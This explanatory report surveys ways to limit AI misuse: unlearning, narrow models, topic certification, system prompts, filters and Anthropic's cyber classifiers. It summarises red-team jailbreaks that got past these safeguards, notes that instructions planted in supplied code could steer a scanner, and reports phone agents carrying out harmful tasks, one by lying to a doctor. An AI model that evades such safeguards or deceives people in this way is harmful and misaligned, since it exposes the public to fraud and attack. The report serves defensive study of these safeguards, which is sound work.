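Developers trained most existing models without such preparations and can only try to remove knowledge of a subject afterward, which researchers call unlearning. One method trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the unwanted subject while maintaining its performance elsewhere. Another scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. Both methods require little compute and appear to work, but the knowledge quickly returns if somebody trains the model a little more.

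In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps explain why. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did.

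The adjustment had changed the model's outputs without removing everything in its parameters that had supported Korean. The researchers then trained a network with random parameters to copy the oracle in the same way, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Its outputs matched those of the adjusted bilingual model, so the difference in relearning speed had to come from what the parameters still contained.

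Training a new model to reproduce an existing model's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues found that it also makes unlearning harder to reverse. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, which after unlearning contain almost nothing useful about the unwanted subject, so any knowledge left in the old model's parameters is not passed on. The result held for Korean and for arithmetic, where the researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. In some cases the distilled model resisted relearning almost as well as one that had never been trained on the subject.

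Building a new model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to the old model's parameters and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the removal more durable but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as with retraining on perfectly filtered data, but it took 60 to 80% of the computation and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

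The method was less impressive in a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It made dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity slower to return, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers had repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it. They expect, plausibly, that a developer with more data and computation would lose less performance, but they did not test this.

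Erasing and filtering can also complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous biological information when the prompt contained it, and that adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking made this harder.

### Making a small specialist

All of these methods start with a general model and remove one subject. A developer worried about misuse might instead prefer a model that does one job well and has no other abilities to remove, such as a coding assistant with no knowledge of virology, which coding doesn't require.

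Training only on the job in question, the obvious approach, can fail. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a reason why in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They trained small networks to tell whether certain positions in a row of 64 ones and zeros held an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy tasks each involved four positions, and the hard task combined all 16.

When the training data included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, most of them within 200 million examples. When the data contained only the hard task, none of the 40 had learned it after 2 billion. This is probably because a network with broad training solves the four easy tasks in its first layer and then only has to combine the four results in the next, which is simple. Without the easy tasks, it has to find the right combination of 16 positions all at once, with no sign that it is getting closer.

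If real skills build on each other like this, some narrow abilities may be out of reach without broad training. That might help explain why OpenAI made its security models by further training general ones. But Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived, and some narrow abilities clearly don't need broad training. Self-driving systems don't need to be trained on web text first, and protein models learn from sequences alone. The experiment shows that broad training is sometimes necessary, but nobody yet knows which dangerous skills require it.

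The alternative is to train a model broadly and then remove what is not required for its task. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting the units that matter least to the chosen task. In networks that had learned two separate hard tasks, they deleted as many units as they could while keeping one task recoverable. Some of the other task often survived too, because the two tasks shared units. The amount of overlap varied between networks, even those that differed only in their random starting point. Extra training that penalised the use of many units separated the tasks and removed the unwanted one completely, but this result came from a toy network with a handful of skills.

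The researchers also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, to specialise in Python code. Pruning followed by a little retraining needed less data than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. However, deleting random parts of the network worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the units the model used for Python were not separate from those it used for everything else.

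This is discouraging for safety. The researchers did not check what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so the experiment does not show that pruning narrowed them in a way that would hinder misuse. Pruning also keeps part of the original network, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that unwanted knowledge survives in the old parameters. The cheapest way to make a specialist may therefore leave more of that knowledge behind than distillation does. A true specialist is also less useful, because it cannot do anything outside its speciality. That may be acceptable for a model that inspects components, but it is much less so for a coding assistant, whose users expect it to understand the business their software is for.

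### A guarantee about staying on topic

None of these methods has been proven to work. Each has withstood the attacks researchers tried, but a better attack might succeed. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a limited mathematical guarantee. Its method leaves the general model's knowledge intact and uses a second model, with deliberately limited knowledge, to check the general model's answers.

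Under their basic definition, a model has an atomic certificate for an answer *y* if its probability of giving *y* is at most some number ε for every possible prompt *x*, including any that an attacker might invent. A domain certificate applies the same limit to every answer in a forbidden set. Since nobody can list every forbidden answer, the researchers calculate the certificate for a test set of off-topic answers and treat the result as an approximation.

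The method, VALID, uses a capable general model, *L*, and a small guide model, *G*, which the developer trains only on text about the permitted topic.

1. *L* drafts an answer *y* to the prompt *x*.
2. The system calculates how probable the answer was according to *L*, given the prompt, and how probable it is according to *G*, which never sees the prompt.
3. It divides the probability from *L* by the probability from *G* and takes the logarithm. If the result is at most *k* times *N*, where *N* is the answer's length in tokens and *k* is a limit the developer has chosen, the user gets the answer.
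4. Otherwise *L* drafts another. After *T* failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

An off-topic answer fails because *L* assigns it a high probability, while *G*, which was trained on nothing like it, assigns it a very low one. The limit grows with length because the gap between the two models adds up token by token, and a fixed limit would reject long answers, even relevant ones.

For the combined system, *M*, Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt *x*:

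M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

With logarithms to base 2, an answer *y* can pass the check only if *L* gave it a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y). A single attempt therefore has at most that chance of producing *y* and passing the check, and *T* attempts have at most *T* times that chance. This limit depends only on *k*, *N*, *T* and G(y), so no choice of prompt can raise it.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, *k* is 2 and *T* is 1. The check then allows a logarithm of up to 20. Emde and colleagues use the per-token probabilities below as an illustration.

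| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token from *L* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token from *G* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Logarithm of the ratio for ten tokens | 10 | 33.2 |
| Result of the check | Accepted | Rejected |
| Upper bound on the answer's probability | 2²⁰ × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ | 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |

Now suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes *L* certain to give the off-topic answer. The probability from *G* is still 0.01¹⁰, so the logarithm rises to about 66. Making the answer more likely under *L* therefore widens the margin by which the system rejects it.

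Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. For the medical system, they paired Llama-3-8B with a guide model less than one-fortieth its size. Without the check, Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on a set of medical research questions. Stricter limits also reject good answers, so the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. At the stricter of these limits, the system lost about a third of its correct answers. The developer also has to train the guide model, run it on every draft, and pay for the computing used in any repeated attempts.

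The guarantee limits only the probability of each forbidden answer separately, and there are a vast number of ways to phrase a forbidden answer. If a thousand of them each had a probability just under the limit, the chance of getting one of them would be almost a thousand times the limit. The researchers suggest that a company handling ten requests a second could hold off-topic answers to about one a year with ε near 10⁻⁹, but that follows only if the combined probability of all forbidden answers is that low.

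The guide also evaluates an answer without using its question. In a system built for tax advice, "once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a return, but the system might also allow it as an answer to how often to shower. A more serious problem is that a small guide may be unable to distinguish a correct sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Other methods examine what happens inside the general model, but they offer no guarantee. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026), for example, presents a detector of off-topic requests that works this way.

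VALID controls the topic of an answer, not its harmfulness. It could stop a medical chatbot from explaining tax fraud, but if the permitted topic is virology, the guide will have been trained on virology and may not distinguish a dangerous answer from an ordinary one. The certificate is therefore most useful where the permitted topic is far from anything dangerous, as with a shop's chatbot, and least useful for a research assistant in a dual-use field. It also applies only to the combined system, so anyone with the general model's weights can run that model without the guide.

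## Putting a general model inside a single-purpose product

A company can usually build a narrow AI product without retraining a model, by renting a general-purpose one and wrapping it in software that offers a single function. Most narrow products now work this way. The model keeps all its abilities, so the risk of misuse depends on how many of them a customer can still reach.

A product can restrict a general model with standing instructions that state the task, a filter that rejects unrelated requests, limits on the tools and data the model can use, and a fixed output format. Many products have only one or two of these restrictions. They work best against a customer who tries to use the model for another task, such as writing scam emails with a shop's chatbot. They do much less to stop a customer who uses the product for its intended task with a harmful aim.

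### Standing instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product places before whatever the customer types. A shop might use one to tell the model to discuss only orders, products and returns. This costs almost nothing and should stop most casual misuse. There is some evidence that system prompts change behaviour. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations.

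The developer's instructions are a weak restriction because the model reads them and the customer's message as one run of text, and only its training inclines it to put the developer first. A persistent customer can argue with the model, as the *AI Dungeon* players in effect did. Exceptions make the restriction weaker still, because if the instructions let authorised staff do more, the model has to judge who is authorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

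Instructions can also stop working even if nobody edits them. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that the underlying model's supplier may release a new version, which changes the product's behavior even though its own code is the same. The product's maker would have to repeat its tests after every new version.

Zhou's main example is an assistant inside a clinical research platform, meant to answer questions about the software. A user with no harmful intent might ask it which treatment to choose, and an answer could break professional rules even if it were correct. Much of the work on keeping models to their task is aimed at this sort of problem, along with wasted computing and embarrassing answers. Its tests therefore tend to use ordinary off-topic questions, and good results on those are fairly weak evidence of how a model would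 handle attackers.

### Rejecting off-topic requests

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "scoping" to the problem of getting a model to answer requests that belong to its task and refuse all others, including harmless ones about poetry or physics. The paper compares instructions in the prompt with three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning; preference learning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the internal activity that leads to unwanted answers.

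They found that scoping was possible across three families of models and many tasks. They also combined methods, ran adversarial tests and varied the range of off-topic examples, which matters because no developer can collect an example of everything a customer might ask. However, the models were from 2024, and showing that scoping can work falls far short of showing that it holds against a determined person.

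A filter outside the model avoids retraining it. Shaheen and Mendelson built one that examines the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 as it processes a request. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity in each layer of the network into about 16,000 features, many of which correspond to concepts a person would recognise. The filter keeps the ten most active features in each layer. It learns which features in one layer usually follow those in the layer before, using only on-topic examples.

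For a feature *i* in one layer and a feature *j* in the next, the detector estimates p(j|i), the probability that *j* is active when *i* is active in on-topic text. A new request's score is the average of −log p(j|i) over all such pairs of active features. The score is higher when these pairs are less likely in on-topic text, and the product rejects any request that scores above a chosen threshold. Because the probabilities are estimated from on-topic text, the developer needs no examples of off-topic requests.

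Shaheen and Mendelson first tried a cruder version that only checked whether a sequence of features had appeared before. Averaged over 12 comparisons, it ranked an off-topic text as stranger than an on-topic one about 92% of the time, compared with 84% when it ignored the order of layers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of off-topic requests, however, it wrongly rejected 39% of legitimate ones. These error rates assume that off-topic text is the thing to detect, as the researchers do for a related score. Under the opposite convention, also common in this field, the detector would wrongly reject 5% of legitimate requests and accept 39% of off-topic ones, which would also be unsuitable for a busy shop.

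The researchers blamed many of these errors on the crude method and replaced it with the scoring described above. They then ran a harder test, in which on-topic and off-topic requests came from the same collection and differed only in meaning. On three of the four collections, the new detector was competitive with a strong existing method. On the fourth, which sorts customer requests into 150 specific purposes, the detector built on the smaller version of Gemma did much worse. Shaheen and Mendelson think the detector cannot tell many of those purposes apart because they activate the same broad features.

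That failure is the more important result for misuse. It is easy to separate a film review from a banking question, but a fraudster who wants something from a bank's chatbot will ask about banking. The test collections also contain only ordinary text, such as news, reviews and customer queries, that nobody wrote to fool a detector. Emde and colleagues' certificate does cover hostile prompts, but it too limits only the topic.

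### Harmful material in a harmless task

A translation service may keep to its task and still translate a threat. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models carry out harmless tasks on harmful text. They used an uncensored model to write answers to harmful questions in ten categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation software flagged. Human reviewers agreed that all 400 answers in a random sample were harmful.

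Chu and colleagues then combined each text with nine tasks that would be harmless on their own, and gave every combination to nine models. The moderation software graded the resulting 12,213 responses per model. A second score, from 1 to 5, rated how closely each harmful response followed the user's text rather than drawing on information from the model's training. Five of the nine tasks show the pattern.

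| Task | Harmful responses, average of nine models | How closely they followed the user's text (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summarising | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Explaining | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Imitating the text's style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| Writing posts on the same topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

The harmful-response rate varied even more between models than between tasks. Averaged over all nine tasks, it was 4.3% for Llama 3, 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The much older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of only 21.7%, so newer models were not reliably safer. The risk of misuse in a translation product therefore depends heavily on which model the company uses, and upgrading to a newer one may increase it.

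An off-topic filter does not help here, because a translation product should accept requests to translate documents. But the harm is of a limited kind. The high scores in the right-hand column mean that the models were mostly repackaging what the user already had. Harmful responses were much rarer when a task required the models to supply more of the content themselves. A translated threat can frighten somebody new, and translated propaganda can reach another country, but the translation gives the person who wrote the original very little new ability.

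It is also debatable how many of these responses were mistakes. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics calls for refusing material that could harm the public. Yet content moderators, journalists and courts need accurate translations of vile text, which a model that always refused would not provide. The grading was also imperfect. On a sample that people had labelled, the moderation software performed about as well as two rival filters that were right roughly 80% of the time.

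A standing instruction to check material for safety before translating it substantially reduced the model's harmful output, although the researchers tested it only on 94 hateful texts, from the category that models already handled best. Filters outside the model were less dependable. Chu and colleagues lowered the detection rate of each of the four filters they tested by at least 25 percentage points.

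### Tools that reach beyond the purpose

If a chatbot can only write text, the customer has to send the email or place the order. A model with tools can act on its own, but only in the ways those tools allow. If a shop's assistant can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in, a user can't trick it into revealing a stranger's address. Ordinary access controls enforce that limit, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Similarly, a user can't trick an assistant into sending messages if it has no tool for sending them.

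This protection disappears when the tool is as broad as a phone. A phone-operating agent looks at the screen and taps, types and swipes for its user. This is a single function, but it covers everything the installed apps can do. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents refuse instructions that state a harmful goal in plain language, without a jailbreak. They wrote 1,381 instructions covering 27 commercial apps and recorded whether each agent refused at the first step. They then ran 50 of the tasks on real phones with five of the agents, while a human reviewer checked every action and blocked the final harmful ones.

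| Model operating the phone | Refused at the first step | Refused at some point on a real phone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no reported phone runs, refused 21.9% at the first step. Refusal rates are higher on real phones partly because an agent may start a task and refuse later, so testing only the first step overstates compliance. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and the other models is too large to be due to chance.

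The two models that never refused are specialists that their developers trained to operate phones. They are narrower than GPT-5.4, but that did not make them cautious. Sun and colleagues did not test the general models behind them, so the specialised training may have removed the refusals, or the general models may have rarely refused to begin with.

Agents refused open abuse, such as harassment, more often than harm that looks like normal use of an app. Fraud can look normal because a message that begins a scam looks much like any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment instructions at the first step and 1.4% of fraud instructions. For Seed-2.0-Pro, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 refused in every category, but its rate was still lower for fraud (41.7%) than for harassment (51.3%).

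The Fudan University researchers defined misuse using laws and regulations that also cover flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. Many people in other countries would not expect an agent to refuse requests for either. Including these categories lowers the overall refusal rates a little, but it can't explain the low rates on harassment and fraud.

The study also gave the agents unrestricted access to the phone, so it measured refusals without the protection a product might add. A company selling a restaurant-booking agent could confine it to a booking app, which would make most of the harmful instructions impossible to carry out. But people want phone agents because they work across apps, so each app a company removes makes the product less useful.

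### Fixing the form of the answer

A product can limit a model most tightly by restricting its output. Suppose a company uses a general model to sort incoming mail, and its software accepts only the answers "spam" and "not spam". The model may be able to write malware, but it can't deliver any through those two labels. Ordinary code enforces this limit, as it does with tools. However, few valuable products can work with only two labels. If the output includes a free-text field, the model can put almost anything in it, and the company must again rely on instructions and filters.

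Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, lies between these extremes. It ran on the general model Opus 4.7 when it opened to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Its scans moved to Mythos 5 in August 2026 and to Mythos 5.1 by September. Anyone who wants to prompt a Mythos model directly has to apply through a vetting programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers for security work. Claude Security's customers do not have to apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

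A customer connects up to eight repositories (stores of source code and its history) and can add documents on how the software runs and who can reach it. The system writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how, and the customer can edit it. The system then scans the code, checks its own findings and returns those that pass. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a finding includes the flaw's location and severity, the evidence for it, how to fix it, and how an attacker would reach and exploit it.

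The customer never exchanges messages with Mythos. The chat window in each project runs on a model that the customer's organisation already allows, as does Claude Code when the customer opens it to write a repair. A version of the scanner that runs inside Claude Code also uses the models in the customer's own account, so Mythos scans happen only in the product that Anthropic hosts.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model should be safer inside a single-purpose product because the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user keep trying to steer the model. A user who can receive only a specific product, such as a patch or an alert, has much less opportunity to do this. Anthropic is helping security companies build Mythos into their own tools on the same principle.

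The OSS-Fuzz results partly support this, since Mythos 5.1's advantage over Opus 5 there was in building exploits, which Claude Security does not offer. If the product's limits hold, its users get the skill that Mythos shares with the weaker model, but not its advantage in building exploits.

A finding is still useful to an attacker because it locates a flaw and explains how an attack would work. A customer could take it to another model for help developing the attack. This risk is tolerable because customers are supposed to scan their own code, so the flaws they learn about should be their own.

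Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from scanning code that belongs to others, including open-source projects outside their own codebase. Connecting a repository requires permission to read it, but that permission doesn't prove ownership. This matters most for open-source software, because anyone can obtain the code. The terms sensibly allow a company to scan open-source components it has built into its own products, so even an honest customer will find flaws in code that thousands of other organisations run.

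How much this adds to the danger depends on what the same customer could get elsewhere. The general public can already use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which is how attackers more often encounter other people's software. Somebody with source code and bad intentions therefore gains little from Claude Security beyond what the public model provides. They would also be using a paid corporate account for which Anthropic does not offer its zero-retention option, and Anthropic may keep data to deal with violations of its rules.

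The claim that customers cannot steer Mythos is harder to assess. They have no prompt box, but they supply code, documents and an edited threat model, and a language model cannot always tell material it should examine from instructions it should follow. The fixed fields and the checks on findings limit what instructions in that material could achieve. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope, but does not describe them.

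Anthropic has tested both the model's ability to find and exploit flaws and the classifiers on the public version. In its August announcement, it argues from the design alone that restricted outputs are safe. It gives no test results and doesn't measure how many false findings the checking stage removes. A direct test would have skilled attackers try to get exploit help from Claude Security, and compare their results with those of similar attackers using Fable 5.1 and unrestricted Mythos.

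The incident record can't yet replace that test, because Anthropic's September threat report covered activity only up to August, and Claude Security started using Mythos on August 21.

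## Blocking dangerous subjects in a general model

Claude Security limits its customers to one function. Claude Fable runs on the same model but lets users type any request and will help with almost anything, though separate software blocks requests in a few dangerous fields. Vetted users of Claude Mythos get the same weights with some of those blocks removed, so comparing Fable with Mythos is the closest available thing to a controlled experiment on blocking.

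Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and the 5.1 versions in September. It built the blocks, ran most of the tests and chose what to publish, so results from outside testers deserve extra weight.

### How a request gets blocked

In its September system card, Anthropic describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. The first stage is a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally while working on a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Because Fable has to compute the probe's input anyway, running the probe on everything presumably takes little extra compute. Having another language model read every conversation would take much more.

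Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber exchanges. It varied these exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding new attacks written by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic explained in June that what happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model. In the chat apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Software that uses Anthropic's API gets a refusal with a reason by default, though its developer can choose a fallback. When Anthropic tested the whole system in September, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic probably still uses the older model for cybersecurity because Opus 5 is much better at building exploits.

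Anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so a fallback answer from it should give an attacker nothing new. An honest user whose question is flagged by mistake still gets a competent reply. Because these mistakes do less harm than plain refusals would, Anthropic can block more broadly.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses to sort cyber requests. Penetration testing, in the second row, means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

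| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
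| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do the work in the high-risk row every day, but a block based on subject has to treat them and criminals alike.

Anthropic calls these precautionary blocks a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material that was blocked as a precaution.

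The biology block was cruder and covered most biology and chemistry requests, which Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic's earlier models had refused only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work, such as predicting which altered viral shells would assemble. It also accepted overly broad blocks so that it could release the model quickly. Two further classifiers screen for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model and for work on building frontier AI models.

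### What the public version loses

When the system blocked requests outright instead of using a fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the result shows only that the classifiers detect open attempts at hacking.

Safeguards can take many turns to recognize a dangerous subject. On ExploitBench, where each run could last 300 turns, Anthropic found that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A user could therefore get some help from Fable 5 before the block. The early steps of an attack are probably of little use by themselves, since the model made no progress when Anthropic enforced the blocks.

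Anthropic infers that, with the fallback on, Fable 5.1 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test and Opus 4.8 would have done the work. Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5.1.

The block removes most of the ability to build exploits but little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. Opus 4.8 built a tenth as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5, but it scored 78.1% on CyberGym, which tests the reproduction of known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. The block therefore leaves an attacker with the best capability that was publicly available a few months earlier, which is considerable for some kinds of work.

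The claim that Fable 5.1 offers no more than Opus 4.8 also has an exception. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws, and the stronger model answers those requests itself. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 4.8 caused at least a memory error on 61.5% of targets, compared with 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. The exception probably gave users little new capability, because Opus 5 was already public, allowed the same searches and did about as well as Mythos 5.1.

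Fable and Mythos should perform alike outside the blocked subjects. Coding is a good place to check, because a programming task can resemble an attack. TechSpot reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards account for the whole gap, they prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos completed. Some of the gap could be chance, since the same model rarely gets exactly the same score twice. Fable 5, released three months before Fable 5.1, scored 42%, so Fable improved more between versions than the safeguards appear to have lowered its score.

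The model's own training also stops some misuse. Anthropic audits its models by having an AI investigator pose as a user and try to elicit bad behaviour. In a September version of this audit, Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and Mythos 5.1 with all except those for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 was only slightly more willing than Fable 5.1 to help with forbidden hacking. When a model already declines most open requests for such help, its classifiers have less to block and are likely to be most useful against people who have found a way to persuade it to comply.

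### How the blocks held up under attack

Red-teamers distinguish a jailbreak that works on one task from a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all of the tasks in a forbidden field. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous because an attacker can reuse it instead of starting over for each task.

| Tester | System under attack | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with blocks similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a single task |
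| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
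| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The Fable 5 system card shows that participants spent those hours mainly on attacking Opus 4.8. The two models had similar safeguards and shared a classifier, but each model needs its own probe. Participants made far fewer attempts on Fable 5, in a short programme that required Anthropic to verify them. In both programmes, participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so a criminal with a paid account might have more freedom than they did.

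Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 with no trained refusals and let it rewind and try again whenever a block stopped it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, with those models' ordinary safeguards on, but it got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The tasks were simple enough for all these models, so Fable 5's lower rate reflects its blocks and not a lack of skill. Anthropic later revised the test and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

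The AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most worrying progress. Within hours of getting access to Fable 5, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it so that the model would sometimes carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but they were modifying the jailbreak and thought it might eventually work. AISI called these findings interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took, because its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

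At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. The September results for Fable 5.1 come from other testers and include no follow-up from AISI, so it is unclear whether AISI's attack ever worked on a complete task or whether Anthropic's later changes stopped it.

AISI's progress is roughly what Anthropic had predicted. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days and looks for attacks spread across many requests. The need for several days of expert work would deter most petty criminals but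 hardly deter an intelligence service, which would also take more care to avoid notice.

Trajectory Labs' later work showed a different limit. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model had done the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same unaided. That may well be right, but to find out, the same testers would need to try with the weaker model alone.

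All these tests concern cybersecurity. They tell us little about how the biology blocks would stand up to a determined attacker.

### How serious a jailbreak is

In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report led to US export controls and a suspension of both models that lasted until July 1. Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested produced the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

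This is a good argument that Amazon's researchers gained no uplift from Fable 5, but a weaker one that the safeguards worked, because the researchers did get past them and what they obtained depended partly on what they asked for. Anthropic replies that the technique only reached into the safety margin and would not have unlocked anything more dangerous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests.

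The dispute lasted for weeks partly because companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a technique on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

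The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A block can therefore become unnecessary once other models can do the same thing, even if the model it applies to hasn't changed.

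On this scale, a technique that takes months of specialist work to discover scores 0 for ease of discovery, which lowers its total. That makes sense for deciding how fast a company must respond, but it means that a universal jailbreak known only to one spy agency would start with a lower rating than the same jailbreak on a public forum. Anthropic can raise a rating when the formula understates the danger. Its statement that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1 still does not rule out one that is powerful and hard to find.

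### Why most alarms are false

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, the results would be:

| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions |
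|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier flags 10,098 sessions, of which 99 are malicious, so it interrupts roughly 100 people who meant no harm for every attacker it stops.

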